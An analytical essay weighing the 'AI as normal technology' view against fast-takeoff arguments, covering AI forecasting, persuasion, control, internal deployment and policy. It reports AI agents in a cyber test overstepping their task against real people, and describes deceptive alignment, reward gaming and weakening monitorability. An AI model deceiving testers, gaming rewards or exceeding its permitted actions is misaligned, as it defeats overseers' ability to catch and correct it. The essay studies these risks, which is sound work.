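This objection defeats the general claim that people are near the limit in most tasks that matter. Narayanan and Kapoor's two examples are both noisy tasks. Mathematics is far less noisy, and AI has now solved important open problems there. But the objection doesn't establish where the limit lies in any particular field, which has to be measured. Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that researchers can try to test. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

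### AI against the best human forecasters

The most direct test of the forecasting prediction comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs regular contests between AI bots and professional human forecasters. Wilson (2026) gives the scores so far in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December. A negative score means the professionals beat the team of bots.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically significant lead for professionals |
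|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The latest contest, between ten professionals and the ten best bots, was effectively a tie (p = 0.935). The professionals still did better individually. Four of them beat every bot, although professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

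Other comparisons also put AI level with the best human forecasters. Stadie, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, reported that their system equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continually updated set of forecasting questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several more systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which call for more judgement than questions about economic data and other statistics. The institute thinks the results are more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI outperforming them. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some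 of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers. This is a serious mismatch because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction singles out teams. Some of the questions also had little to do with geopolitics, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

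Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying the market. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it saw. In a Financial Times test, an AI matched the market on US interest rate decisions while relying heavily on market trackers. Copying the market is a good way to be accurate, but it can't show where the market is wrong.

Superforecasters sometimes beat prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives them a Brier score of 0.086 for 16 US Senate races in November 2026, against 0.101 for Polymarket. A forecaster who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. These figures assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still too close to call, but the superforecasters stayed ahead either way. The comparison included no AI system. The 16 races are also weaker evidence than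 16 independent contests would be, because a national swing affects many races at once. The superforecasters were more confident than the market about Democrats in Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, and all four won, so much of their lead could come from one good judgement about the national mood.

Of these tests, the Metaculus contest is closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's wording of the prediction, because it compares AI with a current team of trained people. However, it isn't limited to geopolitics, and its questions are short-term. AI has not meaningfully outperformed the professionals there, so the prediction stands. But the two would also tie if AI were in the process of overtaking them. If people are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, the bots' score should level off around zero, and if they aren't, it should soon become clearly positive. The change between spring and summer was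 too small to favour either explanation.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. This is much more help than the "simple automated tools" in the prediction would give them, so an AI that only ties with these forecasters may still be better than people using older tools. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks judgement matters less than he had believed, because an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

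AI's speed at forecasting matters even if its forecasts are no more accurate than people's. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that hiring superforecasters for a problem used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. An organisation that can get forecasts of similar quality for thousands of possible decisions has gained power.

To use forecasts in this way, however, an AI would need conditional ones, which estimate what will happen if someone takes a particular action. Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, reports that about a year ago AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still think it is behind top superforecasters. Because nobody can replay history to see what a different policy would have done, the Forecasting Research Institute is turning to Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position,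 change one thing and compare the outcomes. These tests are more relevant to power than the existing contests, because planning depends on knowing the effects of one's own actions.

Alexander also gives AI progress as an area where even the best forecasters have not reached the limit of accuracy. People and AI systems have underestimated its speed year after year. Chance alone would produce errors in both directions, so a better forecaster could correct a persistent error in one direction.

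### Persuasion against self-interest

The prediction about persuasion is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that it concerns persuading people to act against their own interests, and they criticise a study called "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities" because its participants had little or nothing to lose by being persuaded. In some tests, people only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. In others, they could give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. An AI might do well on these tests and still be unable to talk anyone into something dangerous.

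A fair test of the prediction would have AI and trained people try to persuade similar participants to make a real sacrifice. Researchers can't ethically talk people into ruinous losses, so a sceptic could dismiss almost any permissible experiment as too low-stakes. Evidence that AI wins arguments or changes opinions would not refute the prediction either, because people give up little when they change an opinion.

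Narayanan and Kapoor are also unsure how much their prediction should allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion. But patience may be most of the skill of persuading people. A swindler may need months of friendly messages to win a victim's trust, and an AI can keep sending them indefinitely. If Narayanan and Kapoor discount AI's advantage in patience, their prediction excludes one of the most likely ways for AI to be better at persuasion.

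The AI Futures Project argues that someone who had only ever seen their own village could not have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. This is a good reason not to assume that the most persuasive people so far mark the limit, but it isn't evidence that AI will surpass them. A more practical objection is that the prediction about persuasion concerns success per attempt, while power also depends on the number of attempts. An AI no more persuasive than a competent swindler could work on thousands of people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will be much easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion are unfounded. Their case therefore depends more on the persuasion prediction than on the one about forecasting, even though the persuasion prediction is harder to check.

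### Four goals that people run together

In his July 2026 keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan applied the same reasoning to the AI companies' plans. He treats recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as separate goals, though people often treat them as stages of one process. Humanlike AI would match people across a range of cognitive abilities, while economically transformative AI could do a wide range of valuable work. The term AGI (artificial general intelligence) can refer to either. Narayanan compares the field to explorers sailing for Hawaii, who can use one name for all the islands from far away but need separate names as they get closer.

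Narayanan thinks recursive self-improvement could make models much faster and more efficient without making them creative, so it need not lead to humanlike AI. Even humanlike AI, in his view, would not transform the economy immediately, because the barriers to diffusion would remain. He agrees with people who say AGI has already arrived, in the sense that existing models could transform the economy even if they never improved, though dealing with the barriers would take a couple of decades. He therefore rejects the idea of an international race to AGI, since no laboratory milestone would be enough to produce the economic gains.

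Narayanan is right that achieving one of the four goals doesn't logically imply achieving the next. But people who expect a fast takeoff need only a strong tendency for progress on one goal to help with the others. A company whose AI had greatly accelerated research could use it to work on creativity or reliability. The four-way distinction identifies where progress on one goal might not lead to the next, but showing that it won't requires separate evidence.

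Narayanan argues that the bottlenecks to superintelligence lie outside the laboratory. People expect superintelligence to cure cancer, but new treatments need clinical trials that often involve thousands of patients and last 10 to 15 years. Here he judges superintelligence by its results, whereas the AI Futures Project uses the term for an AI far better than people at cognitive work. An AI could meet that definition even if the treatments it developed still needed ten years of trials.

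### Clinical trials, weather and faster learning

The AI Futures Project argues that AI could overcome long feedback loops through data efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. Some people learn far more than others from the same experience, and the group sees no reason why AI should stop at the human level. ChatGPT already had a few hundred million conversations a day in 2025, and an AI that learned efficiently from them might make discoveries in social science without waiting for formal experiments. Companies can also run large, fast experiments on people by varying a chatbot's replies and comparing the responses, as internet companies already do routinely with their products.

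Clinical trials are different because much of their length comes from the need for proof. If a drug causes no serious side effect in 3,000 patients, doctors can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. With 300 patients, they could rule out only rates above 1 in 100. An AI that learned faster would not change this arithmetic, though it could help predict side effects from other evidence. To learn whether a treatment still works after five years, doctors have to follow patients for five years.

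AI could still increase the number of treatments that succeed. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials works, and AI raises that to five in ten by choosing better candidates. The same number of trials would then produce five times as many treatments, even if each trial took as long as before. External limits such as trial length delay the first results of a breakthrough more than they restrict how many follow.

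Weather forecasting has a harder limit, which no amount of intelligence could overcome. Narayanan says chaos, the tendency of tiny differences to grow until they dominate, makes it practically impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead. If errors in measuring the atmosphere doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by only about twenty days. Extending it by a year would take measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more precise.

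Data efficiency therefore limits the scope of Narayanan's argument but doesn't refute it. It could help an AI learn a skill faster, but it can't remove chance or make patients' illnesses progress faster. The obstacles in these examples also limit some kinds of power more than others. An AI could acquire money or political influence without running a clinical trial or forecasting next year's weather, even if it could not cure cancer overnight.

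### Power that people hand over

The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to get past some external limits by influencing bureaucracies. In its 2025 reply it cited a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. This evidence shows how an AI's advice could reach policymakers, but it doesn't show that AI was influencing policy.

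An AI could gain power without superhuman persuasion if its forecasts and plans were usually better than those of an official's own staff. The official would have good reason to follow them, and a rival who refused the advice would be at a disadvantage. People could hand over more decisions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, while remaining formally in charge.

Narayanan thinks a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, whether or not the AI has good aims. He thinks people can prevent it, but says this will require policy and hard politics. This is a recommendation, and it gives little reason to predict that people will follow it.

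This objection weakens premise 4 the most. Capability still does not bring power by itself, but only some of the barriers between the two are physical or statistical. Many are people's decisions about what to grant AI, and people have stronger reasons to grant more to a more capable system. AI companies have already given their research agents computing power, access to their code and permission to run experiments. A fast takeoff would also leave everyone else less time to decide what to withhold from AI.

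## Whether serious harm must wait for deployment

Premise 5 turns Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast into advice. If AI causes harm only once people use it, safety planners can focus on hospitals, banks and email systems, and worry less about what AI companies are building.

Narayanan and Kapoor have stated the premise in a weak form and a strong one. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute said that risks come "primarily" from deployment. Their guide, published five months later in AI as Normal Technology, dropped the qualifier and said that risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", even if AI began to improve itself. One serious laboratory accident would refute the strong form. The weak form allows exceptions, but it is useful to a planner only if those exceptions don't include the worst dangers.

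### How systems earn access

A well-known thought experiment imagines an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes the goal literally, seeks power to achieve it, and eventually uses up the resources people need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system the chance to do this. If a robot sent to get paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. An AI has to behave well in minor tasks before an organisation trusts it with major ones, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology.

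Narayanan and Kapoor also think that markets and regulators reinforce earned access. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, partly because it lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that such a correction could come too late if a company were powerful enough to do enormous damage first. They also say that social media companies had little reason to put safety first, because it is hard to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm, and that regulators were slow to act. Earned access therefore works best where failures are easy to see and someone outside the company can punish them.

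It works least well against an AI that behaves properly only because someone is testing it, a problem researchers call deceptive alignment. If such a system had an independent 1% chance of giving itself away in each test, 100 tests would have a 63% chance of exposing it, and 500 tests a 99% chance. If it never gave itself away, a perfect record would be no evidence of good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They consider this an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use AI to help detect deception.

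They were also fairly relaxed about reinforcement learning, a well-known cause of misalignment. It trains a system by trial and error and rewards success, which can teach the system to exploit the scoring. One boat-racing agent learned to circle the same targets for points and never finished the race. Narayanan and Kapoor expected agents trained this way on a single objective to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article for the news site Axios, reported that reinforcement learning is now helping to produce rapid gains in capability, and that more capable models are better at gaming their rewards. Companies train models on many tasks rather than one objective, so this does not strictly test the prediction. Still, gaming rewards has evidently not stopped models from becoming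 useful enough to keep.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor treat reliance on alignment and constant human supervision as opposite extremes. Relying on alignment leaves safety decisions to the AI while it works. Requiring a person to approve every action gives up much of the benefit of automation, so the person starts approving everything without looking, or a less careful competitor wins. They favour methods between these extremes, many of which come from existing fields of engineering.

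An AI agent that pays a company's invoices could be allowed to read invoices but not to change suppliers' bank details, following the security principle of least privilege (giving each part of a system only the access it needs). Payments could stay reversible for a day. A circuit breaker could halt the agent if it paid out far more than usual, and a simpler, more reliable AI could refer odd payments to a person. Auditors could test the whole system before the company switched it on, and again every few months.

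None of this requires knowing the agent's goals. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that control without alignment does not seem "particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. They don't reject alignment, though, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes it as one part of a broad portfolio of defences.

The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level. In *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But the group doubts that control would hold against much more capable systems, and cites computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password will stop most attackers but nothing will stop Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. Ordinary computer security assumes that defenders know which parts of their systems they can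 trust, that attackers have fewer resources than a state, and that the legal order will outlast the attack. Intelligence agencies can't rely on the first assumption, so they also check whether their own staff are loyal, which is the human equivalent of alignment.

The comparison with Mossad gives the AI both great ability and a state's resources, and premise 4 is a dispute about whether such ability brings such resources. But the assumption about trusted parts can fail with much less capable systems. Developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models. If three safeguards each miss one harmful action in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only one in a thousand. If they share a weakness, as related AI models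 well might, they could all miss the same one in ten.

Monitoring is also getting harder. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divided oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards, and examined how it could degrade. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) followed this up in December with *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which calls an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable. In tests of frontier models before release, they found that many of the properties this depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Monitors read, among other things, the reasoning a model writes down, and Mills reported that newer models reach complex conclusions while writing down less of their reasoning.

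These findings give good reason to doubt that control is easy, though they don't mean that monitors have stopped working. Taylor and colleagues share part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, since they argue that oversight matters more because nobody has solved alignment. But unless research on monitoring keeps up with the models, control will be the temporary measure that the AI Futures Project describes.

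### A model that helps to build its successor

Suppose an AI company has trained a model but not released it, and employees use it to write training code, select data and run experiments for the next model. The implications of premise 5 for AI companies depend on whether this internal use counts as deployment.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines adoption to include a firm's decision to use a technology, so an AI company's internal use of its own models counts as deployment. The premise that serious harm must wait for deployment then holds, but it is no longer a reason to direct attention away from AI companies. They are the first to use each new model, and they use it for unusually consequential work, so a focus on deployment would have to start with them.

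However, Narayanan and Kapoor mostly write as if deployment meant use in the wider world. Their examples are hospitals, cars and phishing emails, and they worry less about a race to develop AI methods than about a race to deploy applications. On that reading, building the successor system counts as development, so the premise that serious harm must wait for deployment is false if such harm can begin while the successor is being built.

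If the first model passed an unnoticed flaw in its aims to its successor, as safety planners fear, the public might come to harm only after the company released the successor. Narayanan and Kapoor could then fairly say that deployment realised the risk. But the best time to prevent a harm can be long before it occurs. A badly designed bridge endangers drivers only once it opens, yet engineers check the design before anyone pours concrete. The recommendation to focus on deployment therefore needs a claim about when people can best prevent harm, which Premise 5 doesn't provide because it is about when harm happens.

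Some harm has occurred before release. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) discusses an incident that the institute reported in August. During a cybersecurity test, AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. This was one of several cases across the sector in which agents did things during tests that their operators had not intended. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reassessed their design. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of control, so the response supports their methods, but the institute needed them during testing. The incident fell far short of catastrophe, so it counts against the strong form of the premise more than the weak one.

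British institutions have begun to treat AI development itself as a source of risk. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including insufficient control over training, containment and internal use before release.

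Earned access is also a weaker safeguard inside an AI company. Cruise had a regulator that could take away its licence. A model that does internal research has no outside customers, and the company that benefits from its work also judges whether it is reliable. The company would notice broken code quickly but could miss a subtle flaw in a successor model's aims for longer. Outsiders have limited ways to check the company's judgement, because the institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. As the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out, this guarantees neither access to models before release nor disclosure of incidents.

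In November, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safe to release. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Doing so would solve most of the problem if danger came mainly from release. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, whose fears don't show how dangerous the models are. The spokesperson, however, was speaking for Anthropic and accepted that the company's own use of a model is a safety problem.

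### When AI runs the company

Narayanan thinks AI-run companies would be a disaster even if the AI were aligned, and he criticizes some safety planning on that basis. In his July keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, he argued that anyone who accepts such a future as inevitable and hopes alignment will make it safe is working against safety.

This is a good answer to people who would hand over control willingly. It is less effective against the fear in *AI 2027*, where competition pushes a company to rely on AI that its staff can barely understand. Alignment is then a precaution in case the politics Narayanan is counting on fails.

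Narayanan's argument also applies to AI companies. If AI chose the research projects, built the next model and judged the results, it would be running the most important part of the company. By his standard, that would be a disaster even before any model was released, whatever the AI's aims.

Narayanan comes close to accepting this in a Substack note about Anthropic's automation figures. He predicts that AI will take over every task people can specify clearly, and that people will keep the vaguer work in between. He calls this human bottleneck essential for staying in control. People need not check every task, but the process must include enough points where they can oversee it. He warns that "full" recursive self-improvement could break this balance, and calls it a more important target for regulation than the amount of computing a company uses.

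Narayanan doesn't think this point is close, and according to Anthropic's figures, none of its work is at the highest level of automation. But the danger he has identified would arise during development, which is hard to reconcile with the guide's claim that effort should focus on deployment even if AI improves itself.

### The asteroid and the nuclear war

No AI with bad aims has caused a catastrophe, so policymakers must decide how much to do about a danger that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. They mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that further research could settle the question.

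They compare the risk of catastrophic misalignment to that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Catastrophic misalignment is similar, in their view, because it depends on assumptions about AI systems that researchers can investigate. They contrast both with nuclear war, where an analyst might put the chance in the next decade at 10%. Most of that uncertainty is about how events will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

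The AI Futures Project calls the distinction incoherent. It argues that someone with perfect foreknowledge would put the chance of nuclear war at 0% or 100% too, and that an unknown fact, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could be decisive. Forecasters don't agree on an objective figure for nuclear war either. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. The group accepts that the chance of AI catastrophe is harder to estimate, but considers this a difference of degree.

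The distinction between kinds of uncertainty can be useful even if it is blurred, because research is more valuable when it can settle a question, and Narayanan and Kapoor do call for more research. But the distinction gives no reason to take a risk less seriously in the meantime, since a 2% chance of disaster is just as bad whichever kind of uncertainty lies behind it. The asteroid comparison also leaves out the difficulty that the most direct evidence about a far more capable AI would come from building one, whereas astronomers can measure an orbit without bringing the asteroid any closer.

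The AI Futures Project uses the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to show the danger of waiting for certainty. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extrapolated from the rising number of cases, while "base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly. If cases doubled every three days, a government that waited three weeks to be sure would face 128 times as many.

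The group acknowledges that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, proved unfounded. COVID-19 was also easier to judge than AI, because there were real cases to count and earlier pandemics to compare it with. The example therefore can't show that catastrophic misalignment is likely, but it does show that waiting is dangerous when a problem grows faster than people can respond, as it would in a fast takeoff.

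### Policy without probabilities

People who work on AI safety often use estimated probabilities to decide which precautions are worthwhile. In the simplest version, a 10% chance of losing something worth U counts the same as a certain loss of 0.1U, and policymakers choose the option with the highest expected value.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this method is unworkable for AI. They argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so the estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. A precaution that costs $1 and would prevent a $1,000 loss is worthwhile if the risk is 1%, because it saves $10 on average, but not if the risk is 0.01%, because it then saves only $0.10.

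"AI as Normal Technology" raises two further objections to restrictions. The first is that nobody can reliably say whether some of them would reduce the danger or increase it. The second is that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

The AI Futures Project replies that great uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if the danger certainly doesn't exist. It says people should use the best tools they have, including expert judgement and common sense. This is right as a general principle, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend doing nothing. They want policies that will still help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions prove wrong.

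Deciding where to direct effort requires some view of what is likely. Planners who pay little attention to internal deployment are acting as if serious harm is unlikely to start there, even if they never estimate the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor's own test counts against that choice, because a policy that covered only public deployment would do nothing about a disaster that began inside an AI company.

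## Resilience or restriction: where each side would put the effort

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort outside AI companies, into helping hospitals, software projects, regulators and newsrooms cope with what those companies release. People who expect a fast takeoff would put it into slowing automated AI research. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can compromise between these approaches, because some measures that reduce one danger make the other worse. Restricting powerful AI to a few closely watched companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate economic and political power, which worries them more.

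### What the normal technology view would fund

Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" to cover shocks as well as harms. A shock could be the theft of a leading model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or a sudden improvement in AI's ability to help terrorists. In a resilient society, such a shock is less likely to cause harm, and any harm is less severe. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to precaution because they think governments can't reliably identify AI's risks before deployment. They also see limits to relying on lawsuits, since it may be unclear what caused the harm.

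They sort the measures into four groups:

- General protection for democratic societies, especially for things AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Capacity to respond, including research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government and international cooperation.
- Practical safeguards that would help whatever happens to AI. Among these are early-warning systems, compulsory reports of harmful incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and incentives for defenders to use AI.
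- Wider distribution of AI and of authority over it, through competition between developers, openly released models and several regulators in place of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people with very different expectations about AI can support the first three groups. They concede that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control. Nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and strong competition makes it harder for developers to slow down together. For now, they recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously, while governments improve their "readiness to change course if the trajectory of AI changes".

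Much of the programme is gathering evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor say that surprisingly little research exists on how criminals actually use AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, draws on news reports, so it reflects what journalists choose to cover. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund better research and, where necessary, require companies to report on use and failures. They also want policymakers to tell researchers what evidence would affect their decisions. One useful kind is evidence about marginal risk, the harm that a model makes possible beyond what people could already do without it.

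In November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani started a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), to do some of this work. Kapoor and colleagues describe resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks, but they also plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement for early warning of it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended research. The team will repeat the test as models improve.

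Narayanan and Kapoor's programme includes help with adoption, because slow diffusion also delays benefits. They point out that regulation can speed up a technology's adoption. A US law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people to trust online commerce. Clear federal rules for small drones in 2016 led to a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots. For AI, they suggest training workers, opening up government data and improving the electricity grid. They would also strengthen the safety net for people who lose work, and consider taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts.

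"AI as Normal Technology" recommends that governments adopt AI, though with some care, to avoid failures like New York City's chatbot, which told businesses to break the law. But if agencies avoid AI altogether, people will ask commercial chatbots about taxes and benefits anyway, and nobody in government will be accountable for the answers.

### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies include export controls on AI chips, licences for building powerful models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor think such policies would be very hard to enforce. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and even a leading model costs little to build relative to a state's budget. Criminals can ignore a licence requirement. Inspectors could watch the largest data centres, but as training became cheaper they would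 have to watch smaller and smaller ones, so the controls would become more intrusive.

If the controls did work, they would create the single point of failure that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. A few companies would supply the models behind most applications, and attackers could exploit a weakness in one model everywhere people used it. Windows worms could spread widely in the 2000s for a similar reason, because so many computers ran Windows. Only researchers at those few companies would have enough access to study the models' safety in depth. And a society that had relied on keeping AI scarce would have few other defences if someone stole the weights or discovered a cheaper way to train models.

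They also argue that restrictions intended to prevent an uncontrollable AI could help to create one, by changing how companies design AI. A developer that doesn't trust its users may leave safety decisions to the model, and then give it access to people's search histories so that it can judge their intentions. The developer may also build whole organisations of AI agents under its own control instead of supplying agents to existing firms. Each of these choices gives AI systems more autonomy or more resources.

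The argument about enforcement is strongest for existing capabilities, which get cheaper every year, and weaker for the research frontier, where companies still need enormous data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves count the cost of computing among the limits on AI research in premise 3. If computing is scarce enough to hold back an intelligence explosion, it is probably scarce enough for governments to regulate. Regulation might slow the leading companies even though it could not keep last year's capabilities from criminals.

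### Thompson's objection

In May 2026, Thompson accepted the economic half of the normal technology view. Growth was average, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, who had seemed likely to lose work to AI. He also thought it normal for a technology to set off a race between attack and defence. Locks and lockpicks, or viruses and antivirus software, had reached a new balance without destroying the world.

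He didn't accept the conclusion about safety. In his view, AI differs from earlier technologies because models can develop dangerous abilities that their developers didn't expect. He thought this could justify extraordinary regulation to stop companies from selling products too dangerous to release.

Kapoor and Narayanan's reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute begins by defining "extraordinary", which Thompson had left vague. A measure is more extraordinary if it acts on predicted harm, if it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking, such as by emergency order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. They regard export controls on chips as modest, and think testing models before release could help defenders prepare.

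Kapoor and Narayanan object more strongly to keeping capable AI scarce. Nuclear nonproliferation has required inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it has been at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent for AI, and they expect open-weight models to match the leading ones within months. A government that insisted on scarcity would have to restrict those models, then ordinary paid access to the best ones, and eventually perhaps the publication of research. Kapoor and Narayanan want supporters of extraordinary measures to say how far they would go.

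Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the history is mixed, since Americans accepted more government surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite.

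Events soon gave some support to their fear of escalation. By late July, according to Fortune, Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. This shows how quickly a government can move from controlling chips to controlling models, though it doesn't show that the officials were wrong about the danger.

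Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow institutional adoption gives no protection against misuse, so this part of their case depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. In cybersecurity, they think the advantage can go to defenders. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it breaks, have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone can download a fuzzer, but defenders gained from them because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan focus on the materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that an attacker needs, beyond information, to make a weapon. Governments can screen orders for synthetic biology products, track dangerous materials, and pay trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls without restricting AI.

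Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect this to go smoothly. They say AI could again upset the balance between attackers and defenders. When worms first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

Almost all of the reply is about misuse. Thompson had also described AI that builds better AI and gives a lasting lead to the country that develops it first, but Kapoor and Narayanan don't discuss this. A better-defended power grid would give some protection against a hostile AI as well as a hostile person, but it wouldn't slow the loop that produced the AI.

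### Finding flaws and fixing them

Software security is a good test of resilience because AI makes flaws easier for both attackers and defenders to find. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a defensive example from Google, which added language models to the fuzzers it uses on open-source software and found possible security problems more effectively than with traditional methods.

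Finding more flaws is partly good, since programmers can't repair a flaw that nobody has reported, but attackers can use known flaws too. Suppose attackers exploit 1% of known flaws. If AI doubled the number of known flaws from 50,000 to 100,000 and that share stayed the same, they would exploit 1,000 flaws instead of 500.

Finding software flaws helps defenders only if repairs keep up. If 100 flaws are reported each week and repairs take ten weeks on average, a steady backlog of 1,000 flaws awaits repair. If AI doubles the reports and repair times stay the same, the backlog doubles too. Keeping it at 1,000 would require repairs to take half as long. AI can help write a repair, but someone still has to check that it breaks nothing else, and every organisation that runs the software has to install it.

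Defences have to be adopted by many organisations, while an attacker can act without waiting for widespread adoption. Hospitals and government agencies, which Premise 1 describes as slow to change, can be just as slow to replace insecure software. Kapoor and Narayanan call efforts such as OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient. They are most concerned about schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies, many of which have weak defences. They want to provide these with AI-assisted security testing, and to pay outside experts for reporting flaws in other systems as well as in technology companies' products.

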